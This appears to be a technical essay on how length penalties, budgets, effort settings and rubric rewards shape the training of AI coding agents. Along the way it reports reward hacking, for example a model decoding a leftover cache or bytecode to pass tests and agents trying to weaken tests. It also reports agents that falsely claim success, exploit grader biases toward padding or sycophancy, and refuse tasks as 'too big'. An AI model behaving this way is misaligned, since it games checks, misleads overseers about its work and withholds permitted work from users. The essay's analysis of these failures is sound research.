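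Applying the length penalty to failed rollouts can also teach the agent to give up on hard tasks. Suppose a task takes 99 units to attempt, which incurs a penalty of 0.18, and the agent has a 10% chance of solving it. If the penalty applies to every rollout, an attempt earns 0.10 − 0.18 = −0.08 on average, which is worse than the roughly 0 earned by giving up at once. If it applies only to successes, an attempt earns 0.10 × 0.82 = 0.082 on average, which is better than giving up. Both Arora and Zanette and Kim and colleagues restrict the penalty to successes for similar reasons. Cursor has not said whether it does.

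Even a well-shaped penalty depends on how the developer measures success. In the worked example, the extra check increased the net reward because it raised the chance of passing, but many useful checks don't raise that chance. An agent that fixes the date in an export's file name might look for other code that uses the same function, find the nightly email job, and warn the user about it. If no test covers that job and the agent isn't otherwise rewarded for the warning, the search adds to x without increasing the reward. The penalty would then train the agent not to look, even if looking takes little effort. A developer who wants that kind of care has to reward it separately.

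### Evidence that the penalty works

Cursor reports that length penalties let Composer 2 learn efficient behaviour, such as making several tool calls in parallel. This fits the formula, because parallel calls take fewer turns. With the invented settings, reading ten files one at a time incurs a penalty of about 0.052, compared with 0.020 for reading them all at once.

Cursor has not published an ablation comparing the model with one trained in the same way without the penalty. This comparison matters more because Cursor was already rewarding efficient tool use and parallel work when it trained the first Composer. In *Building Cursor Composer*, a talk given the month after that model's release, Robinson (2025) said that reinforcement learning had helped it read ten files in parallel instead of one by one. Cursor has not said what form the earlier incentive took. It may have been an earlier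 version of the published penalty or a direct bonus for parallel calls, so it is unknown how much the new formula added.

FrogNano compares training with and without a length penalty, a comparison missing for Composer 2, though its model is far smaller. Kim and colleagues let a successful rollout use up to N tokens without penalty. A longer rollout of n tokens earned 1 − α ln(n/N), which is close to the logarithmic case of Cursor's formula except for the penalty-free allowance. They added the penalty in the third of five training rounds because the model's reasoning had grown longer each round, making training expensive. Compared with a run without the penalty, it limited the growth in tokens and did not noticeably reduce performance. The allowance makes this penalty gentler on short tasks, where Cursor's is steepest, so the result is weak evidence about whether Cursor's version makes an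 agent careless on easy requests.

The same project suggests that a length penalty doesn't always lead to parallel tool calls. Kim and colleagues counted only the tokens the model wrote, not turns or tool outputs. Their final agent made parallel calls just 1.71% of the time, less often than in an earlier round. After further training on rollouts with parallel calls, its average number of steps fell from 53.5 to 36.6, and it scored 59.6% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 61.5% for the original agent. Changes in the training tasks may explain part of the decline in parallel calls. Still, a penalty that ignores turns gives a model little incentive to use fewer of them, and Cursor's decision to count turns and tool calls separately may matter more than the shape of its penalty curve.

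### When a shortcut looks like efficiency

A length penalty ranks successful rollouts by effort, regardless of how they succeeded. Suppose one agent works out a missing function from the surrounding code in 60 units, and another finds a copy that someone forgot to delete in 10. Both pass the tests. With the invented settings, the second scores about 0.09 higher, so training moves the model towards looking for forgotten copies. Finding an existing copy may be good engineering in a real project, but it defeats the purpose of a training task built to teach the model to write the function.

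Composer 2.5 found shortcuts of this kind in its synthetic tasks. For some of these tasks, Cursor had an agent delete a feature from a working codebase, then asked the model to rebuild it and used the project's tests to decide success. In one case, a Python type-checking cache, a file where a programming tool stores information about the code, was left behind. The model worked out the cache's format and recovered a deleted function's signature (the inputs and outputs it expects). In another case, the model found compiled Java bytecode and decompiled it into readable code to reconstruct the interface of an outside library.

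Cursor describes both as reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its reward in a way the designers did not want. It attributes them to creating synthetic tasks on a large scale, not to the length penalty. The details support this, since decoding an undocumented file format takes extra effort, and the model may have done it because it made success more likely. A reward for passing tests is enough to produce such behaviour. A length penalty could strengthen it only where the workaround is also the shorter route.

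FrogNano's record is slightly reassuring on this point. Kim and colleagues checked for reward hacking with a pattern search followed by a vote among three language models. They found attempts in no more than 3% of rollouts at any stage they checked, including stages after they introduced the penalty. The most common attempt was to weaken the tests. No attempts succeeded, because the system restored the original tests before grading. But the search covered known patterns, such as edits to test files and inspection of old commits, and could have missed a trick as unusual as reading a type-checking cache.

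Any penalty that rises with effort will favour a shortcut that is both shorter and successful, so adjusting k or q would not remove it. The developer has to delete the leftover file, block access to it or give the rollout no reward. Cursor found its two cases with monitoring tools that use AI agents to look for suspicious behaviour in the training runs.

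## Other ways to match effort to the task

Composer 2's length penalty uses the same curve for every prompt, so the model learns which tasks need more effort only by comparing its own rollouts. Other developers give the model more direct information, such as a token limit, or let the user help decide how much effort to spend. How much these approaches help depends on where agents misjudge effort.

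### Where coding agents misjudge effort

Coding agents often keep working after they have fixed the problem. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step of each run and later ran the benchmark's tests, which the agent never saw, on each version. They looked at two open models in successful runs on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-Coder had a correct fix at a median of step 30 and stopped at step 48, while Laguna-XS.2 had one at step 38 and stopped at step 95. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna both had a fix by about step 9, then continued for a median of 10 and 6 more steps, respectively.

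Across the models and benchmarks, agents spent 48–63% of the extra steps on checks such as running tests, and most of the rest on reading code. Some of this work was useful, because the agent can't see the benchmark's tests and has to find out for itself whether the fix works. Further checking might also reveal a side effect that no test covers, like the nightly email job in the date example. The number of extra steps is therefore an upper limit on what better stopping could save. But in 1–8% of runs that reached a correct fix, the agent kept working, broke the fix, and submitted the broken version.

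Coding agents spend some of their effort repeating work. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) counted three kinds of repetition: retrieving code the agent had already retrieved, writing nearly the same script again, and rerunning the same tests on unchanged code. At least one of them appeared in 79% or more of tasks, and together they accounted for up to 22.75% of a task's cost.

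Agents also stop too early. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested whether agents can keep building on their own code through successive development steps. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. The agent ended by citing the time limit in only 3%. Agents usually stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In one task, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a software library without being asked, which changed where the program sent two web requests. Another run made the same upgrade but compared the program's behaviour with the original, noticed the difference, undid the upgrade and passed.

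*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which tested agents on research tasks, reports a more extreme case. One agent wrote down a hypothesis, ran no experiment and finished after four turns and about 65 seconds with the message "Ready for your next instruction".

Checking was therefore wasted effort in some runs and decided the result in others. A check is worth doing if it could reveal something the agent doesn't already know, but a penalty on total effort applies equally to useful and repeated checks.

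The right amount of effort also varies with difficulty. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested reasoning problems rather than agent tasks. Accuracy on easy problems peaked at about 1,500 thinking tokens, while hard problems benefited from up to about 8,000, so a single limit would not suit both.

### Penalties scaled by the success rate

Reinforcement learning already runs several rollouts of each prompt, so the share that succeed gives the developer a free estimate of how hard the prompt is. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, multiplied the length penalty by this share. The reward for an answer is

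r = s − β × N × max(p, 1/K)

where s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, N is the answer's length, p is the share of the K attempts that were correct, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose K is 16 and β makes 1,000 tokens cost 0.01 when every attempt succeeds. The same 1,000 tokens cost 0.0025 if four attempts succeed and about 0.0006 if none do. The model is under pressure to be brief mainly on prompts it finds easy.

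They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100 steps, after which it used about half as many tokens without a significant loss of accuracy. It used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of problems as on the easiest 30%, up from 2.41 times before this training. However, a model trained with Arora and Zanette's penalty, which doesn't scale with the success rate, had a ratio of 4.57. The comparison is rough because the two models had different training data and settings, but the scaling may explain only a small part of the improvement.

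Standard GRPO can also cancel the scaling when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Every rollout of a prompt has the same p, so if all of them succeed or all fail, p scales every difference in reward equally and the division removes it. A prompt the model never solves then pushes it towards short answers as strongly as one it always solves. Composer 2's training omits the division, so it would not have this problem.

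*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a length penalty for a general reasoning model that applies only to answers close to the maximum length. The penalty is relaxed for correct answers to hard prompts but applies in full to wrong answers. Most answers to a hard prompt are wrong, so most of the long attempts still receive the full penalty, which could teach the model to give up sooner. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes another safeguard, which switches the penalty off whenever accuracy across a batch drops. This protects average accuracy but doesn't separate easy prompts from hard ones.

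For coding agents, a bigger problem is that the success rate doesn't measure how much work a task takes. An agent may succeed every time at renaming a function in 300 files, but the job still takes many steps, and this method would apply its highest penalty to each one. Composer 2's curve suits such a task better because the penalty for each additional step falls as the work goes on. A task with weak tests also looks easy, so this method would penalize extra steps most when the agent should investigate further.

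The estimate is also noisy when there are few rollouts. If the agent's true success rate on a prompt is 50%, eight rollouts will produce two or fewer successes, or six or more, about 29% of the time. Extra rollouts take a lot of compute when coding tasks are long.

### Training with a stated budget

A developer can instead state a budget in the prompt, vary it during training and reward the agent for succeeding within it. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues did this with models of 4 and 9 billion parameters in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026). The main tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out requests by writing Python over several turns. At every turn, the agent saw its total budget and how much remained. They trained separate models for budgets of tokens, API calls (calls to outside software) and steps,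 using the same variant of GRPO as Composer 2.

Stating the budget was not enough. With 36 steps allowed, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model solved only 37% of tasks within budget, and the smaller model solved 19%. Training on success alone helped, but the resulting model used about the same effort whatever the budget. Models trained with budget-based rewards generally used more steps or tokens when the budget was larger and when the task was harder.

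The budget-trained models also learned to combine API calls in one step. The prompt advised every model to do this, but the model trained on success alone made only about one call per step. Three of the budget-trained models made around 1.9 calls per step when they had 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32.

The choice of reward affected how cautious the agents became. One rule gave a reward of 0 to any rollout that exceeded its budget, even if it succeeded. Across all budgets, this rule was on average 3.3 percentage points behind the best rule for each budget. Agents trained with a harsher rule, which gave −1 for any overrun, generally kept to their budgets best, but the average gap grew to 6.0 points.

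For example, an agent near its limit might have a 40% chance of finishing successfully in time and otherwise overrun. Under the milder rule, continuing is worth 0.4 on average and stopping is worth 0. Under the harsher rule, continuing is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the agent does better to stop and fail within budget.

A linear penalty on effort from the first step, the rule closest to an ordinary length penalty, scored 3.75 points below the best rule. Lamb and colleagues used one random seed per setting, so the small gap between the linear rule and the milder one may be due to chance.

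The main weakness is that somebody has to choose the budget before anyone knows how much work the task needs. A developer who reports a wrong date in a file name can't tell whether the fix will take five turns or fifty. The agent leaves the work unfinished if the budget is too low, and a budget that is far too high may have no effect. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Claude Opus 5 used a median of 420 thinking tokens per turn under a limit of 32,000 and 387 under a limit of 4,000.

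### Choosing whether to think first

Some models decide whether to think before they answer, a feature called adaptive thinking. Cursor advertised it in Composer 1.5, and Claude models have it too. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude may answer a simple factual question directly but reason first about a difficult bug. It decides separately for each request, so a conversation can have turns with and without thinking.

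One way to train a model to choose whether to think before answering is to sample rollouts with and without thinking for the same prompt, and subtract a penalty for effort from each reward. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 for answering directly and 0.05 for thinking first. If the success rates are 95% without thinking and 97% with it, the average rewards are 0.94 and 0.92, so training favours the direct answer. If the success rates are 40% and 70%, the average rewards are 0.39 and 0.65, so training favours thinking.

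*The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems with thinking switched on and off. With a limit of 256 tokens, the model scored 87.5% when it answered directly and 18.0% when it thought first, mostly because it ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. Thinking first matched the accuracy of direct answers only when the limit rose to 2,048 tokens, and it then used 744 tokens on average, compared with 153 for direct answers. This suggests that skipping thinking on easy problems could greatly reduce token use, and that forcing a model to think under a tight token limit can be worse than no thinking at all. But the model did not choose whether to think, and the problems were far simpler than coding tasks.

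A coding agent has to make its first choice about how much effort to spend before it has seen any code. A stack trace followed by the word "fix" looks like a small request but may not be one. The agent can correct a bad choice on a later turn, after it has opened the files. Training can also go wrong if direct answers do badly early on, because the model then stops trying them and has few chances to discover the prompts on which they would be good enough.

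### Alternating budgeted and unbudgeted training

Moonshot AI had trained Kimi K2.5 to use fewer tokens before Cursor built Composer 2 and 2.5 on it. Moonshot had noticed that models trained under rigid budgets often failed to use extra tokens on hard problems when later given them. Its solution, Toggle, alternates between two kinds of training, switching after a fixed number of iterations.

In the budgeted phase, a correct answer earns its reward only if it is within a length limit. Each problem has its own limit, based on the lengths of the model's correct answers at the start of training. The limit applies only if the model's average accuracy on that problem has reached a threshold. In the other phase, the model can use up to the maximum length and earns the normal reward.

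Suppose a problem's correct answers at the start of training are 4,000, 6,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 14,000 tokens long, and the developer sets the budget at the median, 7,000. A correct answer of 9,000 tokens then earns nothing in the budgeted phase and the full reward in the other phase. If too few of the model's attempts are correct to reach the threshold, the 9,000-token answer earns the full reward in both phases.

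Moonshot tested Toggle on an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Output fell by 25–30% on average with a negligible effect on performance, and the model's reasoning contained far fewer repeated checks and mechanical calculations. When Moonshot trained only on mathematics and programming, answers to science and general knowledge questions became shorter too.

The released Kimi K2.5 uses fewer tokens than K2 Thinking on some benchmarks and more on others. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, K2.5 scored 85.0% with about 18,000 tokens per answer, while K2 Thinking scored 82.6% with 25,000. On the science test GPQA Diamond, K2.5 used 14,000 tokens and K2 Thinking used 13,000. The two models differ in many other ways, so these figures don't isolate Toggle's effect. They also come from reasoning problems rather than long coding sessions.

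Moonshot sets each problem's budget once and never updates it. If the model's first correct answers use more tokens than necessary, the budget is too generous from the start, and it constrains the model even less as the model improves. Like FrogNano's penalty, the budget counts only tokens, so it gives the model no direct incentive to use fewer turns.

Composer 2.5 may have inherited some of this efficiency, but Cursor has not said how much of it remained after its own training.

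### Effort levels that users set

Many models now have an effort setting, which lets users choose between speed and thoroughness for each request. Anthropic's *Effort* documentation lists five levels for its recent models, from low to max. Lower levels reduce thinking and lead to fewer, shorter tool calls. OpenAI offers up to seven levels, from none to max, depending on the model.

The user sets a general preference with these levels, and the model still adjusts its effort to each task. Anthropic calls the setting a behavioural signal, not a strict budget. At a low level, Claude still thinks about difficult problems, but less than at higher levels. OpenAI's models likewise use fewer tokens on simple tasks than on hard ones at any given level.

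According to Lamb and colleagues, Moonshot trained a separate expert model for each of Kimi K3's effort levels, using rewards with a sharp cut-off, and then trained a single model to imitate them all.

Anthropic warns that in long agent prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely at low effort to skip a search, skip a check or stop early. But higher settings don't always help. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared default and high effort on a test of teamwork. High effort raised the scores of five of the six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. On tasks that called for initiative, Kimi's pass rate fell from 52% to 27%. At high effort it wrote 26% more tokens but investigated less, making 54 tool calls per run instead of 89.

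Some waste seems unaffected by the effort setting. *Sophrosyne* (2026) found that agents working with databases looked up table structures up to 65% more often than their queries required, and that raising effort to the maximum made almost no difference.

The default level matters because most users keep it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the company lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium on 4 March 2026. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. A separate bug had been deleting the model's earlier reasoning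 since 26 March, so not every complaint from that period was about effort.

Users told Anthropic they would rather start with more intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks. This suggests they found too little effort worse than too much, at least in that product. Users notice immediately when an answer is slow, but a careless answer may waste more of their time later.

### Prompts and other changes to the harness

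Prompts can change a model's effort without any training, sometimes by accident. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, tested seven models on 24 coding tasks with 18 versions of the instructions, in 4,644 runs. Asking for a comparison of several approaches multiplied the thinking tokens of the six open models by 2.4 to 7.4 but did not improve results. These runs succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 96.5% with the ordinary prompt. Asking for unusual certainty led agents to recheck facts they had already settled. Runs with the most repeated checking cost about 18 times as much as runs with none and were no more successful.

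A better prompt specified the scope, called for the smallest sufficient change and included a stopping condition. On clear tasks it did no harm, though it reduced thinking in only one model. On an ambiguous task, three of five runs failed, compared with none of five under the ordinary prompt, because the agents did not read a requirements file in the project. Five runs is a small sample, but the cause is obvious, and so is the remedy of telling the agent to look for evidence in the project before deciding it has done enough.

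The effect of any such change also depends on the harness. Weinberger and Hozez tested an automatic controller that adjusted effort for Claude Sonnet 5. It cut costs by about 75% in DeepSeek's harness, where heavy reasoning was the default, but only about 19% in Claude Code. All 15 runs in DeepSeek's harness succeeded with and without the controller, so the tasks were too easy to show whether lower effort would hurt performance on harder tasks.

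An instruction about message length can affect the quality of an agent's code. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy, Anthropic told Claude Code to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in its final response, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing found no problem, and the instruction went live on 16 April. Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests, found that the instruction lowered performance on one of them by 3%, and removed it on 20 April. Anthropic did not explain the drop. An agent may use the text it writes between tool calls as a plan for later turns. If so, a strict word limit would remove useful planning along with the padding.

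Cursor has also used prompts to correct a model that put in too little effort. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe a model that began to refuse work as its context filled up, saying the task seemed too big. They called this "context anxiety" and reduced it by adjusting the prompt. They do not name the model or say how often it refused before and after the change.

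A harness can also give the agent a better way to stop. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents coding tasks with obstacles that only outside help could remove. The agents often had enough evidence within a few steps that they needed help, but kept trying, used unwanted workarounds or claimed success. A tool that let them hand the problem back reduced the share of runs that used their whole budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. A length penalty might also shorten such runs, but it wouldn't give the agent a way to tell the user what it needs.

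Prompts and harness changes are easy to reverse. Anthropic, for example, removed its word limit after four days. Trained habits are harder to remove, but they don't require the user to write the right prompt. Developers can combine the two approaches, as they do when they train a model to respond to effort levels.

| Method | What it needs | Who decides the effort | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
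| Penalty scaled by success rate | Several rollouts per prompt and reliable tests | The model, from habits learned in training | Charges most for long but easy tasks and for tasks with weak tests |
| Stated budget | Training across many budgets | The user or harness sets the limit; the model divides it up | The budget doesn't fit the task, or the agent gives up near the limit |
| Learned choice of thinking | Rollouts with and without thinking | The model, at each request | Skips thinking on requests that only look simple |
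| Alternating training | Correct answers from which to set budgets | The model, from habits learned in training | Budgets become too loose as the model improves |
| Effort levels | A model trained to respond to them | The user or the product's default, then the model | Most users keep a poor default, or extra effort goes into the wrong activity |
| Prompts | Tests of each wording with each model and harness | Whoever writes the prompt, then the model | Cuts useful work or causes needless checks |

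## Rewarding communication over a whole session

An agent can spend the right amount of effort on a task and still report its work badly. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor trained Composer 2 with a length penalty and with auxiliary rewards for coding style and communication, as well as penalties for product-specific faults. The report's one example of such a fault is an agent that creates to-do items and leaves them unfinished. A developer then can't tell whether the agent skipped the work or did it and forgot to tick it off.

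Cursor has not published the graders that produce these rewards.

### How much communication should count

Suppose three rollouts attempt to fix the date in the export's file name. Rollout A fixes it with 10 units of effort and ends with Message A, which earned 1 of the 8 marks in the sample rubric. Rollout B fixes it and also looks for other code that uses the same function, for a total of 14 units of effort. It ends with Message B, which earned 7 marks. Rollout C gives up after 2 units and ends with a frank account of the failure, which earns 6 marks. The reward is 1 if the code passes and 0 if it doesn't, minus the length penalty with the same invented settings as before, plus w times the share of marks earned.

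| Rollout | Code | Marks | Reward if w = 0.01 | Reward if w = 0.1 | Reward if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passes | 1 | 0.955 | 0.966 | 1.204 |
| B | Passes | 7 | 0.951 | 1.030 | 2.693 |
| C | Fails | 6 | −0.007 | 0.060 | 1.485 |

Only the middle weight ranks the rollouts sensibly. At the lowest weight, the better report adds less to the reward than the extra effort subtracts, so training favours the misleading report. At the highest weight, an agent that gives up and explains itself well scores higher than one that fixes the bug but reports it badly.

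In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the model being trained compares its own rollouts of the same task, and these comparisons adjust the rollouts' rewards. The adjustment is at most a₁ for a pass and a₀ for a failure, with a₀ + a₁ less than 1 so that every pass outscores every failure. The main runs adjusted only the failures, by up to 0.15. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 32.1% for a model trained on test results alone. The comparisons concerned debugging rather than communication, but the result shows that an auxiliary reward need not reduce success.

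Such a limit is still not enough, because it applies to single rollouts while training optimises the average reward. Suppose w is 0.5 and the agent can use its last few turns to either polish its report or test its code. Polishing raises the report's score from 0.2 to 0.8, which adds 0.30 to the reward. Skipping the tests lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points, which reduces the average reward by 0.20. Training would therefore favour polishing, even though no failure can outscore a success at that weight.

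Auxiliary rewards may be most useful when every rollout of a prompt fails. The tests then give all of them the same score, whether the agent admitted the failure or claimed success. A reward for accurate reports scores the rollouts that admitted failure higher, provided the grader can identify them.

### Rules, model graders and their biases

A simple rule can score faults that a program can count, such as to-do items left open at the end of a session. For most other aspects of communication, a developer can have a language model grade the rollout against a rubric. The grader reads the request and the agent's messages and decides whether each criterion holds. A program then divides the combined weight of the satisfied criteria by the weight of all the criteria. If the criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the agent satisfies the first and last, its score is 4/6, or about 0.67.

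If a grader makes the same mistake consistently, training teaches the agent to exploit it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using a 7-billion-parameter model that answered medical and science questions. A panel of three stronger models rechecked the criteria that the model had newly learned to satisfy, according to its grader. During medical training with a weaker grader, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

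Even the better grader rewarded padding. Judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. This is probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something. Rubric authors can easily list what an answer should contain, but not all the ways it might mislead or ramble. The sample rubric for an agent's final report is better because half its marks depend on avoiding false claims and useless sentences.

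A length limit may not fix this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar decline in medical answers from a model trained on the sum of rubric items. Making the answers 42% shorter left their appropriateness unchanged. Reweighting the rubric didn't help either, and the trained model scored 25.3 for appropriateness, down from 54.1 before training.

Graders also reward confidence. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a grader gave high marks for mere assertions that an answer was correct. When a language model regraded the answers, the score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. At one point in training, 41% of the groups of eight answers to a prompt had received full marks for every answer. The model can learn nothing from the rubric in such a group, but it can still learn from a length penalty. If a coding agent were trained with both, the penalty would then favour the shortest report that satisfied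 the grader, whether or not it was true.

This bias is especially harmful in coding, where developers often complain about false reports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an evaluator who credits what an agent says it did without checking the records rewards the report rather than the work. A grader for a coding agent should therefore see the command log and the changed files as well as the final message.

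Evidence of a bias towards agreement is more mixed. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a rubric-based reward to the preferences of each of three language models, whose instructions discouraged sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The reward fitted to Gemma's preferences still favoured sycophancy, while Qwen's was close to neutral and GPT-OSS's penalized it. Because the rubric listed sycophancy as a separate item, the researchers could see the fault and correct it.

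Favoring brevity can also encourage agreement. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) examined 14,375 model responses to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After controlling for model and prompt, they found that responses endorsing the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Disagreement usually needs an explanation, so a reward for short messages could discourage an agent from telling a developer that they have blamed the wrong module.

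Stronger graders still have these biases, but to a lesser degree. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 kinds of bias, including length, assertiveness and sycophancy, and found that most graders were susceptible to many of them.

### Side effects and patches

Cursor noticed two unwanted habits while training Composer 2. The model left its reasoning in code comments, and it sometimes stopped using its other tools and did everything through the terminal. The comments stay in the project after the session, and later readers have to work around them. Shell commands can also read, search and edit files, but a developer may find a long command harder to follow than an edit to a named file. Cursor has not said what caused either habit.

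Its remedy was to monitor the model during training and add rewards for behaviour when needed. Both habits suit this approach because a program can easily measure the length of comments and the share of tool calls that go to the terminal.

Some evidence suggests that patches like these can keep up. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes training a coding agent with a filter for badly specified tasks and a monitor for suspicious behaviour. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the agent's rate of shortcut solutions fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while its rate of legitimate solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that their models exploited nearly the same mix of grader mistakes throughout training. The mistakes became more frequent under the cheap grader, but a developer who had studied the early ones would have recognized the later ones.

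However, fixing one fault can cause another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on general chat prompts, using a reward model to score its answers and a linear length penalty. As they strengthened the penalty, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have missed the problem. The penalty was responsible, since training without it left confidence and accuracy at their original levels.

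Patching therefore seems adequate for faults that someone can see and count, but not for subtler ones such as overconfidence. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained model's own output after each correction. They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without creating another. Cursor monitored the model as it trained, so it was at least looking at the right output. But it combined a length penalty with rewards for communication, and it has not reported whether Composer 2 became more confident or more agreeable as a result.

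### Training an agent to ask

Two experiments on coding tasks show what auxiliary rewards can achieve when a request is vague. In both, a language model played the user and answered the agent's questions using a full description that the agent could not see.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, cut descriptions of software bugs from an average of 194 words to 11. They trained Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model, to find the functions that needed changing, with GPT-5 Nano simulating the user. Seed-OSS earned a reward for finding the right functions, plus 0.05 if all its questions were easy to answer from the full description. It lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require work from the user, such as reading the code.

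Each simulated user also had a preference about questions. For example, some wanted only multiple-choice questions, and others wanted no questions. The agent earned another 0.05 for respecting the preference and lost points for violating it. Rules scored 6 of the 20 preferences, and a language model scored the other 14.

The table compares the results on vague requests. The score for finding functions drops when the agent misses a function or names a wrong one. A session counts as easy for the user if every question was easy to answer and the agent did not submit a wrong answer without asking.

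| Model | Finding the functions | Sessions easy for the user | User's preference followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS, before training | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Seed-OSS, rewarded only for the task | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Seed-OSS, with all rewards | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6% | 13.0% |

Training on the task alone made the model less considerate. The extra rewards greatly improved its behaviour and barely lowered its main score. The model also learned when to ask questions, asking at least one in every session with a vague request but seldom any when the request was precise.

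Without the bonus or penalties for questions, the agent asked 4.65 questions per session, and only about half were good. With the penalties alone, it asked 0.81. With both, it asked 1.10, and 93% were good, so the small bonus kept the penalties from suppressing useful questions.

The researchers then tested the agent on complete repairs, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Its success rate rose from 29% to about 36% on vague requests, but fell from 55.8% to about 53% on the original, precise ones. This drop of about three tasks could be chance, but training the agent to ask questions may also have slightly hurt its performance on requests that need no clarification.

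Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a separate 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to ask all its questions before a coding agent began work. In their tests, GPT-5 played the user. They didn't reward CLARITI for successful repairs, because running the coding agent after every set of questions would have been too expensive. A grader instead scored the questions on four qualities with equal weight:

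- whether the request had left the answer out
- whether the questions were specific to the problem
- whether the user could answer them
- whether the answers would help with the repair

They derived the weights for helpfulness from 700 earlier runs, in which error messages had been the most valuable kind of missing information.

The coding agent solved 22.4% of 250 bugs from vague reports without questions, and 41.6% from full descriptions. With the vague reports, it solved 36.8% when CLARITI asked questions and 35.6% when GPT-5 did, a difference of three bugs. CLARITI asked 3.0 questions per bug, while GPT-5 asked 5.1.

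Each of the four criteria blocks a different way to earn an easy reward. Without the check for redundancy, the model might read that a build had failed with exit code 1 and ask for the exit code. Users can always answer such questions, so the model would be rewarded for asking them even though the answers didn't help. When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than asking nothing. For one bug on which GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer, CLARITI asked none.

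Both experiments trained agents to ask good questions, but neither rewarded an accurate final report. The omission was noticeable in the agent that Sun and colleagues trained, as some users complained that it claimed to have verified its work when the tests could not run.

### How well simulated users stand in for people

Simulated users make it practical to run thousands of training sessions, but an agent trained with them may learn habits that work only with simulators. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

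The simulators made the agent's job easier because they volunteered more information at the start and were less likely to object when something went wrong. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. An agent trained with these simulators would get little practice with terse, impatient users.

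Simulators also grade more generously than people do. GPT-5.1 rated how human the agent seemed higher than people did, by 55% of the rating scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. Prompting a simulator to behave more like a person made some traits more realistic but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Compared with real users in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated users made the agent look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

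Both studies used customer service, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to coding. Developers have begun to base coding simulators on real sessions. *SWE-DIVE* (2026), for example, draws its simulated users' roles from behaviour in the SWE-chat logs. In one role, the user gives broad instructions and leaves most decisions to the agent.

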